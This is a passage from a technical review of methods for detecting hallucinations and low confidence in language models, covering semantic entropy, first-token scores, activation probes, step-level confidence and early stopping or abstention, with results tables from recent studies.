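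Li, Dai and Li tried to make repeated errors detectable by training the model on several wordings of each correct answer, then training it to prefer varied sets of answers over repetitive ones. The idea is that varied versions of a correct answer will keep the same meaning, while those of a wrong answer will diverge in meaning. Averaged over three models and three datasets, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.71 to 0.76. About half of this gain may not come from variety, because ordinary fine-tuning already reached 0.74.

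### What recent tests found

Later researchers have mostly used semantic entropy as a baseline to beat, so their results indicate how it performs outside the original papers. The table shows its AUROC in two of these studies, *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) and *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026).

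| Study | Models | Questions | Samples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues, 2023 | OPT | TriviaQA | 10 | 0.83 |
| Farquhar and colleagues, 2024 | Six chat models | Five sets | 10 | 0.79 on average |
| Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025 | Four small models | TriviaQA | 20 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Li, Dai and Li, 2026 | Three small models | Three sets, including TriviaQA | 9 | 0.66–0.78 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Two small models | Commonsense and maths | 3 | 0.59–0.70 |
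| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Six reasoning models | Four sets, including TriviaQA | 5 | 0.45–0.80 |

The way the 2025 study labeled hallucinations probably explains much of its high scores. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli counted a question as free of hallucination only if at least 18 of the 20 samples matched the reference answer. A question with 15 right answers and 5 wrong ones therefore counted as a hallucination, which made disagreement among the samples part of the definition of an error. Scores were lower in the studies that judged only the main answer.

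In the same study, the best agreement score depended on the task. The researchers set each detector to raise false alarms on 10% of the good questions. Lexical similarity, which measures how many words the samples share, was the best single score for two of the four models on CoQA. On TriviaQA, it caught as few as 30% of the hallucinations, while semantic entropy caught 76–87%.

The remedy combines four scores. For each score, the system takes 1,000 questions that the model answers reliably and computes the share that look at least as suspicious as the new question. It flags the new question if any of the four shares is below a cut-off, which is adjusted for making several comparisons. The combination caught 82–91% of hallucinations on TriviaQA and 57–71% on CoQA, where semantic entropy caught 51–57%. It wasn't always the best method, but it avoided the worst failures. Like its components,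 it can't detect an error that every sample repeats.

The original methods look weak on reasoning tasks. Liu and colleagues also tested SelfCheckGPT, which scored between 0.60 and 0.76. They argue that samples are harder to compare when many different chains of reasoning are valid. Their main comparison used only three samples per question, so it may understate how well the methods work with ten or twenty.

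### Comparing the reasoning as well as the answers

Samples can agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. Wang and colleagues asked a reasoning model which city the multinational company founded by Robert Smith is headquartered in. The model answered New York in three of four outputs, after reasoning about Smith Barney in one, a firm called "Smith & Nance" in another and the advertising agency Ogilvy in the third. The answer was a hallucination, but a detector that compared only the answers would have found strong agreement.

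Their detector, RACE, compares the reasoning too. A model with 8 billion parameters first condenses each chain to the steps that lead to its answer. RACE then adds up four scores:

- how strongly the steps of the main chain contradict the sampled chains, with more weight on the steps that matter most to the answer
- how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings
- how poorly the main chain predicts the sampled answers
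- what share of the names in the original reasoning disappeared when the model condensed it

On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, RACE scored between 0.77 and 0.81 on seven reasoning models. Semantic entropy scored between 0.52 and 0.56 on the six for which the researchers could compute it. Most of that gap comes from SINdex, a refinement of semantic entropy that looks only at the answers, not the reasoning, and scored between 0.74 and 0.78 alone. Adding RACE's other three scores to it gained between 1 and 4 points.

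The condensing step seems essential. A contradiction score computed from the uncondensed chains and used alone had an AUROC of only 0.54–0.66 on HotpotQA. Long chains contain false starts and abandoned ideas, so two sound chains can appear to contradict each other. RACE isn't always the best method. For QwQ-32B on SQuAD, it scored 0.77, while plain semantic entropy scored 0.80.

### One generation instead of ten

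Ten samples of a short answer all start from the same first-token probabilities, so sampling estimates a distribution that the model has already computed. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) asked whether a detector could read these probabilities directly, without sampling.

Their method generates one answer, always choosing the most probable token. It skips spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:" to find the first token with content. It then takes the 100 most probable candidates for that position, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and computes

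φ = 1 − H / ln 100

where H is their entropy in nats. The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. For the earlier example of Canberra at 0.70, Sydney at 0.20 and Melbourne at 0.10, H is 0.80 and φ is 0.83.

Gabriel and Wang tested this on three instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each answered 1,000 short factual questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA without looking anything up. The comparison method drew ten samples, clustered them by meaning and measured the share that agreed with the main answer.

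| Method | Answers generated | PopQA AUROC | TriviaQA AUROC | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token score | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Agreement in exact wording | 11 | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Model states its confidence | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

The first-token score beat agreement in meaning by a statistically significant margin in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two as matching. The scores also overlap, with correlations from 0.54 to 0.76, and combining them raised AUROC by only 0.021 on average. On these short answers, clustering by meaning added almost nothing to comparing exact wording.

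This makes the ten samples hard to justify for short factual questions, at least when the system has access to token probabilities. The result may not carry over to other answers. If a model might answer either "John Adams" or "John Tyler", the first token is "John" in both cases and looks certain. If its probability is split between "Paris" and "It's Paris", the first token looks uncertain even though the answer is the same. The test also covered only English questions and small models. Gabriel and Wang don't expect the score to catch confident errors reliably, so it shares the main weakness of sampling.

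Other substitutes use the model's internal state. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024. These classifiers estimate semantic entropy from a single generation's activations, so the system needs many samples only to train the probe.

For reasoning tasks, Liu and colleagues measure how far the model's internal state is from the point where the model would choose a different token, and average this distance over the whole response. The best version of this method scored between 0.69 and 0.78, ahead of SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy in every comparison. Its lead over SelfCheckGPT was 5 to 12 points on commonsense questions but only 1 or 2 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The lead can also shrink on TriviaQA, where right and wrong answers are often only a few tokens long.

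A single generation may contain information that sampling misses. *The Alignment Paradox* found that self-consistency was close to guessing on the confident answers, while the entropy of the model's final output distribution reached an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral and 0.73 for Qwen. Even when the top token has a probability above 0.95, how the remaining probability is spread over other tokens helps predict whether the answer is right. At an AUROC of around 0.7, however, many errors still rank below correct answers.

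### Long answers

Most of these results concern answers that make a single point. If a model writes Elena Marsh's biography twice, one version may cover her family and the other her career, so the two texts can differ without contradicting each other.

SelfCheckGPT handles such omissions badly. Its language-model version prompts a model to judge whether a sample supports the sentence, so a biography that never mentions the medal counts as evidence against the sentence. The NLI version ignores the "neutral" class and divides the probability of contradiction by the combined probability of contradiction and implication. If the classifier assigns 98% to neutral, 1.5% to contradiction and 0.5% to implication, the sample still contributes a score of 0.75.

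Farquhar and colleagues split the answer into claims, as FActScore does, instead of matching whole texts. A language model writes questions that each claim would answer. For "She won the Holt Medal in 1972", one question might be "When did Elena Marsh win the Holt Medal?" The original model answers each question three times, and the system computes the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. If two of the four give 1972 and two give 1974, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The claim's score is the average entropy over its questions.

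In a test on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, the method ranked false claims above true ones better than two methods that ask GPT-4 whether a claim is true. However, one of those two methods gave slightly higher accuracy on the remaining claims after the most suspect 20% were discarded. The test is small, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

The number of generations grows quickly. With two questions per claim, the five claims in the original Marsh sentence would need 30 new answers, plus the calls that split the text, write the questions and compare the meanings. The wording of a question can also cause the check to miss an error. "When did Elena Marsh win the Holt Medal?" assumes that she won it, so if the model consistently answers "1972", the entropy is low even if the medal doesn't exist.

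## What confidence in a single step measures

A system that acts before an answer is complete needs a score for unfinished text. Papers often call this score the confidence in a step, but the phrase can mean three different probabilities:

- Step confidence is the chance that the step itself is right, taking the earlier steps as given.
- On-track confidence is the chance that the reasoning so far is sound.
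- Answer confidence is the chance that the final answer will be right.

Low step confidence is a reason to redo the step, and low on-track confidence is a reason to return to an earlier one. If answer confidence is low, it may be better to abandon the trace or give the question to a stronger model.

### One derivation, three verdicts

Suppose a model is asked how many seats are usable in a hall that has 14 rows of 12 seats, with 8 seats broken. The right answer is 160. The table shows four steps the model might write, with invented percentages in the last column.

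| Step | Is the step right? | Is the reasoning so far sound? | Chance of a right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 12 = 158 | No | No | 30% |
| 158 − 8 = 150 | Yes | No | 20% |
| Check: 140 + 28 = 168, so 158 was wrong | Yes | Yes | 95% |
| 168 − 8 = 160 | Yes | Yes | 100% |

A detector of derailed reasoning should flag the subtraction in the second row, but a detector of bad steps shouldn't. The third row corrects the error, so the reasoning is sound again and the answer will probably be right.

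Answer confidence can also be low before anything has gone wrong. If a problem is too hard for the model, a correct first step barely improves its chances of solving it. An error also doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, examined 2,017 maths solutions that contained an error and found that 231 (about 11%) still ended in the right answer, for example because a later mistake cancelled the first.

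Studies differ in how they label the steps after a corrected error. Lu and colleagues count the reasoning as sound again after a correction, as in the table. Theron counts every step from the first error onwards as off track, as do Alvarez and Baheri (2026) in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*. Under this second rule, the last two rows would both be "No" in the third column, so the same detector could get quite different scores in these studies.

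Without corrections, errors compound, so on-track confidence should equal the product of the step confidences. Six steps at 95% each give only 74%.

Earlier text can also lead a model to misstate something it knows, as in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) calls such errors in reasoning "context-sensitive factual hallucinations". Asking the model about the fact separately could therefore overestimate the chance that the step is right.

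Token probabilities don't directly estimate any of the three quantities, whether a system averages them over a step or over a sliding window of recent tokens. For example, after writing "14 × 12 = 158", a model will probably give "150" a high probability as the result of the subtraction.

### Forecasting the final answer

Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Generation Process*, trained models to estimate answer confidence at any point in an answer. Their method, FineCE, defines it as

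Conf(s) = P(the final answer is right | s, M)

where s is the question plus whatever the model M has written so far. The definition depends on the model because a stronger one might recover from "14 × 12 = 158" more often. The same unfinished text would then deserve a higher score.

FineCE gets its training labels by sampling. The model first writes several answers to each question with the randomness turned up. FineCE cuts these answers off partway, groups the fragments by meaning and keeps one from each group, which greatly reduces the number of completions needed. The model then completes each remaining fragment several times, and the share of completions that reach the correct answer becomes the fragment's label. If 3 of 10 completions after "14 × 12 = 158" reach the correct answer, 160, the label is 0.3. Complete answers are labeled 1 if correct and 0 if not. FineCE then fine-tunes the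 model to state the label for a given piece of text.

Han and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on six sets of questions. FineCE's AUROC, averaged over positions in the answer, was 0.71 to 0.79, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for LECO, an earlier step-by-step method. After the first paragraph alone, FineCE's AUROC was 0.66 to 0.74.

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. FineCE's average calibration error was between 7 and 20 percentage points, depending on the model and the questions.

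The researchers conclude that the estimates are reliable about a third of the way through an answer. This conclusion seems fair for school maths but not for every kind of question. In a test with Llama 2, the first paragraph ended 22–30% of the way through the answer, and the calibration error at that point was 10 points on GSM8K, 17 on TriviaQA and 27 on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

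Some of the signal probably comes from the difficulty of the question rather than from the reasoning. For Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, FineCE had an AUROC of 0.76 when given only the question, 0.66 after the first paragraph and 0.69 after the second-to-last. For Llama 2, however, the AUROC rose as the answer progressed, from 0.67 to 0.74 and then 0.78. A score that reflects only difficulty can't help a system choose the best of many traces sampled for one question, because the difficulty is the same for all of them.

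An optional extra step adjusts each score using text that comes later:

Conf′ = α × Conf + (1 − α) × (average confidence over sampled continuations)

Here α is the weight on the original score. Looking two positions ahead reduced the calibration error of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on CommonsenseQA from 15.3 to 12.6 points. However, the system has to generate the continuations first, so it loses part of the advantage of scoring early. Han and colleagues left this step out of their main comparison to keep the amount of computation equal.

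Reported accuracy on GSM8K rose by 39.5% when only answers above a confidence threshold were kept. The gain was measured only on the remaining answers, so it doesn't show that the model solved more problems. The method also needs a final answer that is clearly right or wrong. For a question such as how to stay healthy, it isn't clear what answer confidence would mean.

### Asking the model after every step

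Having the model state its confidence as it works takes less computation. Theron prompted models to give two percentages after every step: the chance that this step is correct, and the chance that all steps so far are correct. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi-4) wrote 15,200 solutions to problems from GSM8K and MATH-500, a harder set.

Claude Opus 5.5 then looked for the first wrong step in each solution, without seeing the percentages. On 100 flawed solutions with human labels, it picked the exact labelled step 85% of the time. Theron analysed only problems that a model solved in 15–85% of its attempts. Excluding problems that were clearly too easy or too hard for the model reduces how well a score can do by tracking difficulty alone.

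Stated confidence hardly changed when the models made errors. Average on-track confidence ranged across models from 95.1% to 99.9% at the first wrong step, and from 95.5% to 100% in error-free solutions. Llama's on-track confidence dropped by 10 points or more at 8.7% of first errors, while the other models' confidence dropped that much at fewer than 2%.

Step position can inflate AUROC here because every step after the first error counts as off track, so the off-track steps are mostly late ones. A detector using only the step number would have an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.74. Theron removed this advantage by comparing steps only with others at the same position. On-track confidence then had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56, close to guessing.

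The models also barely distinguished between the two questions. At the first error, their step confidence and on-track confidence differed by less than half a point on average. Qwen's on-track confidence was 9 points higher than the product of its step confidences, so its on-track confidence didn't reflect how small risks add up.

In the second part of the study, Theron altered the stated percentages. The software cut a solution off right after the first wrong step, set both percentages to 95%, 50% or 10%, and had the model continue eight times. In another condition, it kept the original percentages but added a sentence saying that the step might contain an error. Theron also tried 95% and 10% after correct steps. The table shows the percentage of continuations that ended in the right answer.

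| Model | Wrong step, 95% | Wrong step, 10% | Wrong step, error sentence | Sound step, 95% | Sound step, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 21.2 | 27.5 | 37.0 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 35.2 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral | 4.7 | 8.4 | 13.3 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 43.0 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

A low number helped every model recover from a wrong step, even though it didn't indicate what the mistake was. It also made every model spoil some solutions that had been going well.

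The models seem to respond to the confidence value rather than to the error. In a further condition, the prompt told them to re-examine their work whenever on-track confidence was below 50%. After a value of 10%, Llama re-examined its work in 92% of continuations and Phi-4 in 84%, and each model's rate was the same whether the step was wrong or sound. Theron detected this behaviour by searching for words such as "wait" and "mistake", and a manual check found that the search was right 94% of the time.

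These results show how accurate an outside detector would need to be before its alarms did more good than harm. The minimum share of alarms that must be real is

loss on sound steps / (gain on wrong steps + loss on sound steps)

For Llama, the loss is 13.0 points and the gain is 10.2, so at least 56% of alarms must be correct. The threshold is 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral. This calculation is somewhat optimistic because it assumes a correct alarm comes exactly at the first error.

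All four models are small, and none had the training in long reasoning that newer models get. The experiment tested only the confidence percentages that the models wrote down. Theron didn't check whether token probabilities were lower at the wrong steps, or whether the models would have recognised their errors in a separate session. They might have, since GPT-4 identified most of its own false claims that way in the test by Zhang and colleagues.

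### Training a probe to spot invented names and dates

A model's activations may contain signs of an error that its stated confidence doesn't show. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) trained probes to find such signs in long factual answers, concentrating on entities such as names, dates and citations. An entity occupies definite tokens, so a detector can score it as soon as the model writes it, whereas a claim often isn't complete until the end of the sentence.

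To get the labels, the researchers first had models answer thousands of prompts about topics, famous people, court cases and research that requires citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then marked the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail could be labelled a hallucination.

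The probe itself is very simple. As the model processes token i, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state hᵢ. The probe takes this list from a layer about 95% of the way through the model and computes

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

Training adjusts the probe to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the probe's scores don't fit the labels. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is −ln p for a token labeled as hallucinated and −ln(1 − p) for any other, where p is the probe's score. This causes a problem when only part of an entity is wrong but all of its tokens are labeled as hallucinated. Suppose a model writes that Elena Marsh won the Holt Medal in "1972" instead of 1974, using the tokens "19" and "72". If the probe scores them 0.1 and 0.8,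 their losses are 2.30 and 0.22. The large loss on "19" pushes the probe to flag a correct token.

Obeso and colleagues therefore added a span-max loss, which considers only the highest score in each entity. For "1972", that is 0.8, so the loss is just 0.22. For a supported entity, the same rule penalises the highest score, so the probe has to keep all of the tokens low. The full loss is

L = (1 − ω) × Σ aᵢ × CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω × Σ CE(yₛ, max pᵢ)

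CE is cross-entropy, and y is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers all tokens, with a weight aᵢ of 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for the rest, and the second covers all entities s. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and then mainly from the most informative ones.

A stronger version also trains adapters, which are small additions to the model's own layers. They improve detection but, unlike a linear probe, can change what the model writes. Penalizing these changes seems to solve most of the problem. With a strong penalty, detection on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.89, and GPT-4.1 rated the model's answers better than the original model's 53% of the time.

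The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The last column shows how many hallucinations the version with adapters caught when the threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of supported items. HealthBench contains medical questions, and the training data included neither it nor MATH.

| Test | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC | With adapters, AUROC | With adapters, recall |
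|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (long answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (reasoning) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

On long answers, the better probe misses more than a quarter of hallucinated entities while wrongly flagging one in ten supported entities. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for high-stakes use. The share of its flags that are correct also depends on how common hallucinations are. Using the same score to halt an answer midway doesn't make the score more accurate.

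Errors in the labels limit both how well the probe can be trained and how accurately it can be tested. A human annotator agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 entities. When the researchers inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

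The method is also weak at detecting false relations between real things. If a model writes that Niels Bohr won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics, both Bohr and the prize are real, but Einstein won it. The labelling system sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, so the probes can catch some of these errors, but the training doesn't target them.

The probes may not measure the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. When Obeso and colleagues ran probes on text from other models, the AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC on text from the probe's own model. A probe attached to a larger model did better, even on text that the larger model hadn't written. This suggests that the score depends largely on whether the model reading the text has the knowledge to recognise a false detail. If so, a probe should have trouble with facts that its model has learned wrongly, much as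 sampling does.

Unlike the earlier results, the MATH result measures how well the probe predicts a wrong final answer. Worked solutions contain few entities to check, so the researchers scored each solution by its highest-scoring token. An AUROC of 0.88 is encouraging for a probe trained on names and dates, but it doesn't show that the probe can find the wrong step.

A more flexible probe may do better than a linear one. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.95 on LongFact for a small neural network and 0.90 for a linear probe. It lists the same two values for accuracy, so one set of figures may be a mistake.

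### Finding the wrong step in finished reasoning

Several detectors target reasoning errors directly. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenHD, a set of small models that score every token in a finished solution. They don't need the solution to be divided into steps, whose boundaries are often unclear in free-form text.

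For the training data, GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions to maths problems, and four other language models marked the fragments they considered wrong. The researchers combined these markings, giving more weight to models that agreed with a stronger labeller on a small validation set. The combined markings scored 78 out of 100 against the stronger labeller's markings, compared with 60 when all four models had equal weight.

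The test measures the detector's F1, which combines precision and recall, on solutions with errors. On solutions without errors, it measures the share of tokens the detector doesn't flag. The table gives both as percentages for MATH-500.

| Detector | F1 on flawed solutions | Unflagged tokens in sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| TokenHD, 0.6 billion parameters | 63.6 | 94.8 |
| TokenHD, 8 billion parameters | 64.6 | 98.7 |
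| QwQ-32B | 55.1 | 99.8 |
| o4-mini | 71.4 | 99.9 |

The smallest detector was better at finding errors than QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times its size, but it also flagged 5% of the tokens in sound solutions, compared with 0.2% for QwQ-32B. The comparison depends partly on each detector's threshold, although TokenHD also did better than the four labelling models on measures that don't use a threshold. GPT-5 and o3 supplied the reference labels, so the scores measure agreement with other models. Human raters gave these labels an average of 4.6 out of 5 for maths.

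TokenHD's results were weaker on text unlike its training data. The largest detector, when trained without code, had an F1 between 41 and 49 on two coding tests. Adding code to the training data raised these scores to between 70 and 74. On maths solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash, F1 was 41, and adding Gemini's solutions to the training data raised it by only one point. A detector that works on one model's reasoning may not work well on another's.

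Alvarez and Baheri look for the first wrong step in the hidden states. They average the states over each step to get one point per step, and treat the solution as a path through these points. They expect correct reasoning to move fairly smoothly along the path and an error to cause a sudden jump. They prove that a threshold can locate the first error if the jump is large enough. If an error leaves the hidden states looking normal, no detector of this kind is guaranteed to find it.

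Their analysis also shows why a valid step on a false premise is hard to detect. About 84% of first errors fell outside the main region of correct steps, but only 41% of the steps after an error did. Many of these later steps look normal because they are normal, apart from the wrong value they start with. The researchers used the correct labels to choose the view for this measurement, so the separation would be less clear in practice.

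The version that needs no labels reads the whole solution in both directions, so it can't run during generation. On ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions with human labels for each step, it ranked steps better than token entropy did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.57. But it identified the first error only 34% of the time, compared with 46% for token entropy.

A step's position may explain part of this gap. Alvarez and Baheri use the same labelling rule as Theron, who found that the step number alone gave an AUROC of about 0.7. A detector that sees the whole solution can easily learn that late steps are more often off track. The two studies use different solutions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

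The detector also failed to transfer to other models. In a separate comparison, its AUROC was about 0.94 when it was trained and tested on the same model, but only 0.33 to 0.59 when it was tested on the other two. In several cases, it ranked steps worse than chance.

### Early errors are the easiest to miss

Lu and colleagues built two probes that work during generation, a step probe and an on-track probe. They trained the probes on about 202,000 labelled steps from Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

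The step probe reads a weighted average of the hidden states of a sentence's tokens. Later tokens get more weight, up to 2.7 times that of the first, because they can reflect everything earlier in the sentence. The average leaves out earlier steps because they would increasingly outweigh the new one as the reasoning grew. This probe had an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.93, 3 to 6 points higher than that of a version that averaged over the whole text so far.

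The on-track probe also receives the step probe's score. Its training includes an extra penalty when the step score is higher than the on-track score:

penalty = (step score − on-track score)² × (step score)²

The penalty is 0.29 if the scores are 0.9 and 0.3, but only 0.004 if they are 0.3 and 0.1, so weak suspicions have little effect. There is no penalty when the on-track score is higher, because the reasoning can still be off track during a valid step.

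Averaged over all steps, the on-track probe's AUROC was about 0.88 for all three models. At the last step, where the probe's output amounts to a prediction about the final answer, the AUROC fell to 0.73 for Llama and 0.81 for Qwen but rose to 0.92 for DeepSeek.

The labels mix on-track confidence with answer confidence to some extent. Claude had been told whether the final answer was right when it labelled the steps. The researchers then discarded any trace whose last on-track label didn't match the answer, which removed traces that reached the right answer but were still labelled "off track" at the end because of an uncorrected error. Experts checked 5% of the remaining data and agreed with more than 96% of the labels, but real traces are messier than these filtered ones.

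The on-track score rises quickly after an error and falls slowly after a correction. In one example, the step score dropped as soon as the model corrected itself, but the on-track score came down only after several more sound steps. A system that stopped whenever the on-track score was high could discard a trace in which the model had just corrected its error.

The step probe for Llama detected only about a third of the errors early in the reasoning but over 80% of those late in the reasoning. About three quarters of its alarms were correct in both parts, so its early weakness was missed errors rather than false alarms.

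A rough calculation shows how much work those missed errors waste. Suppose 100 traces of 30 steps go wrong at step 5. A probe that immediately catches a third of these errors saves about 830 of the 2,500 remaining steps. If another 100 traces go wrong at step 25 and the probe immediately catches 80% of those errors, it saves 400 of 500 steps. The early alarms save more steps, but the missed early errors waste almost 1,700 steps and the missed late ones only 100. The waste would be smaller if the probe caught some of the early errors later.

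A lower threshold for early steps would probably help. The probe ranks early steps well (its AUROC is higher there), but most early errors score below the fixed threshold of 0.5. But errors are rarer among early steps, so more of the extra alarms would fall on sound steps. In Theron's experiment, casting doubt on a sound step cut the share of right answers by 3 to 18 points, even without an instruction to re-examine the work.

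## Stopping or discarding reasoning when confidence falls

A system that scores confidence while text is still being generated can stop when the score is low. It can decline to answer the question, end one reasoning trace while others continue, or end all sampling and answer from the traces it already has. None of these actions corrects a mistake, so the useful measures are how many errors they remove, how many correct answers they lose, and how much text generation they avoid.

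### Declining to answer

Obeso and colleagues used their probe for invented names and dates to decide when to stop an answer. Their system checked the probe's score at every token while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 answered SimpleQA questions. If any score passed a threshold, the system halted the answer and replied "I don't know".

Monitoring with a threshold of 0.5 reduced the share of questions the model attempted from 76.1% to 19.1% and raised its accuracy on the questions it attempted from 27.9% to 50.4%. The table shows these results as percentages of all questions.

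| | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 21.2 | 54.9 | 23.9 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 80.9 |

The rule removed 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the right ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this impractical for users who expect a system to be both accurate and helpful. The rule gives up 11.6 right answers to avoid 45.4 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. Half of the remaining answers are still wrong. The results were worse for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which lost 71% of its right answers and was still wrong on 89% of the questions it attempted.

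This experiment doesn't show any benefit from acting early. SimpleQA answers are short, and a system that applied the same threshold to the finished answers would decline the same questions.

Acting early matters more for long reasoning. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, treat declining as a move with its own reward. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and declining earns r, which stands for the value of passing the question to a person or a stronger model. Their rule is to stop as soon as

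P(the final answer is right | the text so far) < r

The left side is answer confidence, and r plays the same role as the threshold t in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose.

In the earlier example of the hall with broken seats, answer confidence was 30% after "14 × 12 = 158" and 20% after "158 − 8 = 150". With r at 0.25, the system would stop at the second step. Stopping there is better than committing to finish the trace, but the system could also read one more step before deciding. That step corrects the product and raises the confidence to 95%. Davidov and colleagues prove that, with exact confidence values, their rule is at least as good as never declining or choosing whether to decline from the question alone. A single check at a fixed later step can still beat their rule if traces often recover before that step.

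In their experiments, a small probe on the model's hidden states estimated the confidence. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard competition problems, a Qwen2.5 model got 43% right without declining. When it declined 90% of the time, it got 91% of the rest right, compared with 75% for the best alternative method. For Phi-3, a weaker model, accuracy rose from 16% to 64%, compared with 34% for the alternatives. But declining 90% of the time limits any method to 10 right answers per 100 problems, and Qwen gave about 9 instead of 43.

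Models can also abstain on their own, but they don't always do it well. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form. It got 63.7% right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it skipped 56.6% of the questions and got only 69.1% of the rest right. Abstaining at random would have left accuracy at about 63.7%.

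The model's token probabilities were a much better signal, with an AUROC of 0.90. GPT-4o abstained more often when its confidence was lower, but the change was gradual, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. The prompt's warning that some questions might have no correct option may also have confused the model, since every question had one.

Training models to reason at length seems to make them worse at abstaining. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned versions. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions than at answering answerable ones, and they wrote long chains of reasoning when they should have declined. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*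 (2026) describes models that recognise that a question lacks necessary information but answer it anyway. To fix this, it makes the model judge whether the question is answerable before trying to solve it, and stop reasoning if it decides the question is not.

### Ending one trace and keeping its answer

A system can also cut a trace short and prompt the model for its answer. Most such rules require high confidence. DEER stops when the model's confidence in its current answer passes a threshold, EAT stops when the entropy of the next token settles, and other rules stop when several successive answers agree. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) warns that when a threshold is applied at each step, a brief dip in entropy can trigger it without real certainty. The paper's method averages over intermediate answers and looks for a lasting change.

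Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show that answer confidence alone can't tell a system when to do this. Suppose two traces each have a 50% chance of ending in the right answer. If the model stopped now, its answer would have a 75% chance of being right in the first trace and 25% in the second. Stopping helps the first and hurts the second. The expected gain is

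gain from stopping = P(the current answer is right) − P(the final answer will be right)

Watching answer confidence over time doesn't solve the problem. An accurate forecast already accounts for the harm further reasoning is likely to do, so its expected next change is always zero.

To measure the gain from stopping early, Zhou and colleagues found 379 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model already had the right answer to a maths problem, and had it continue four times from each. Continuing reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the points, so all the losses came from the other 31.

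They then replayed stopping rules on other traces. Even a perfect rule, given the right answer and able to stop at the best moment, raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one. It also saved 39% of the tokens. None of the 44 practical settings they tried on the smaller model improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. For example, a rule that stopped when successive answers agreed saved about 42% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 65.5%.

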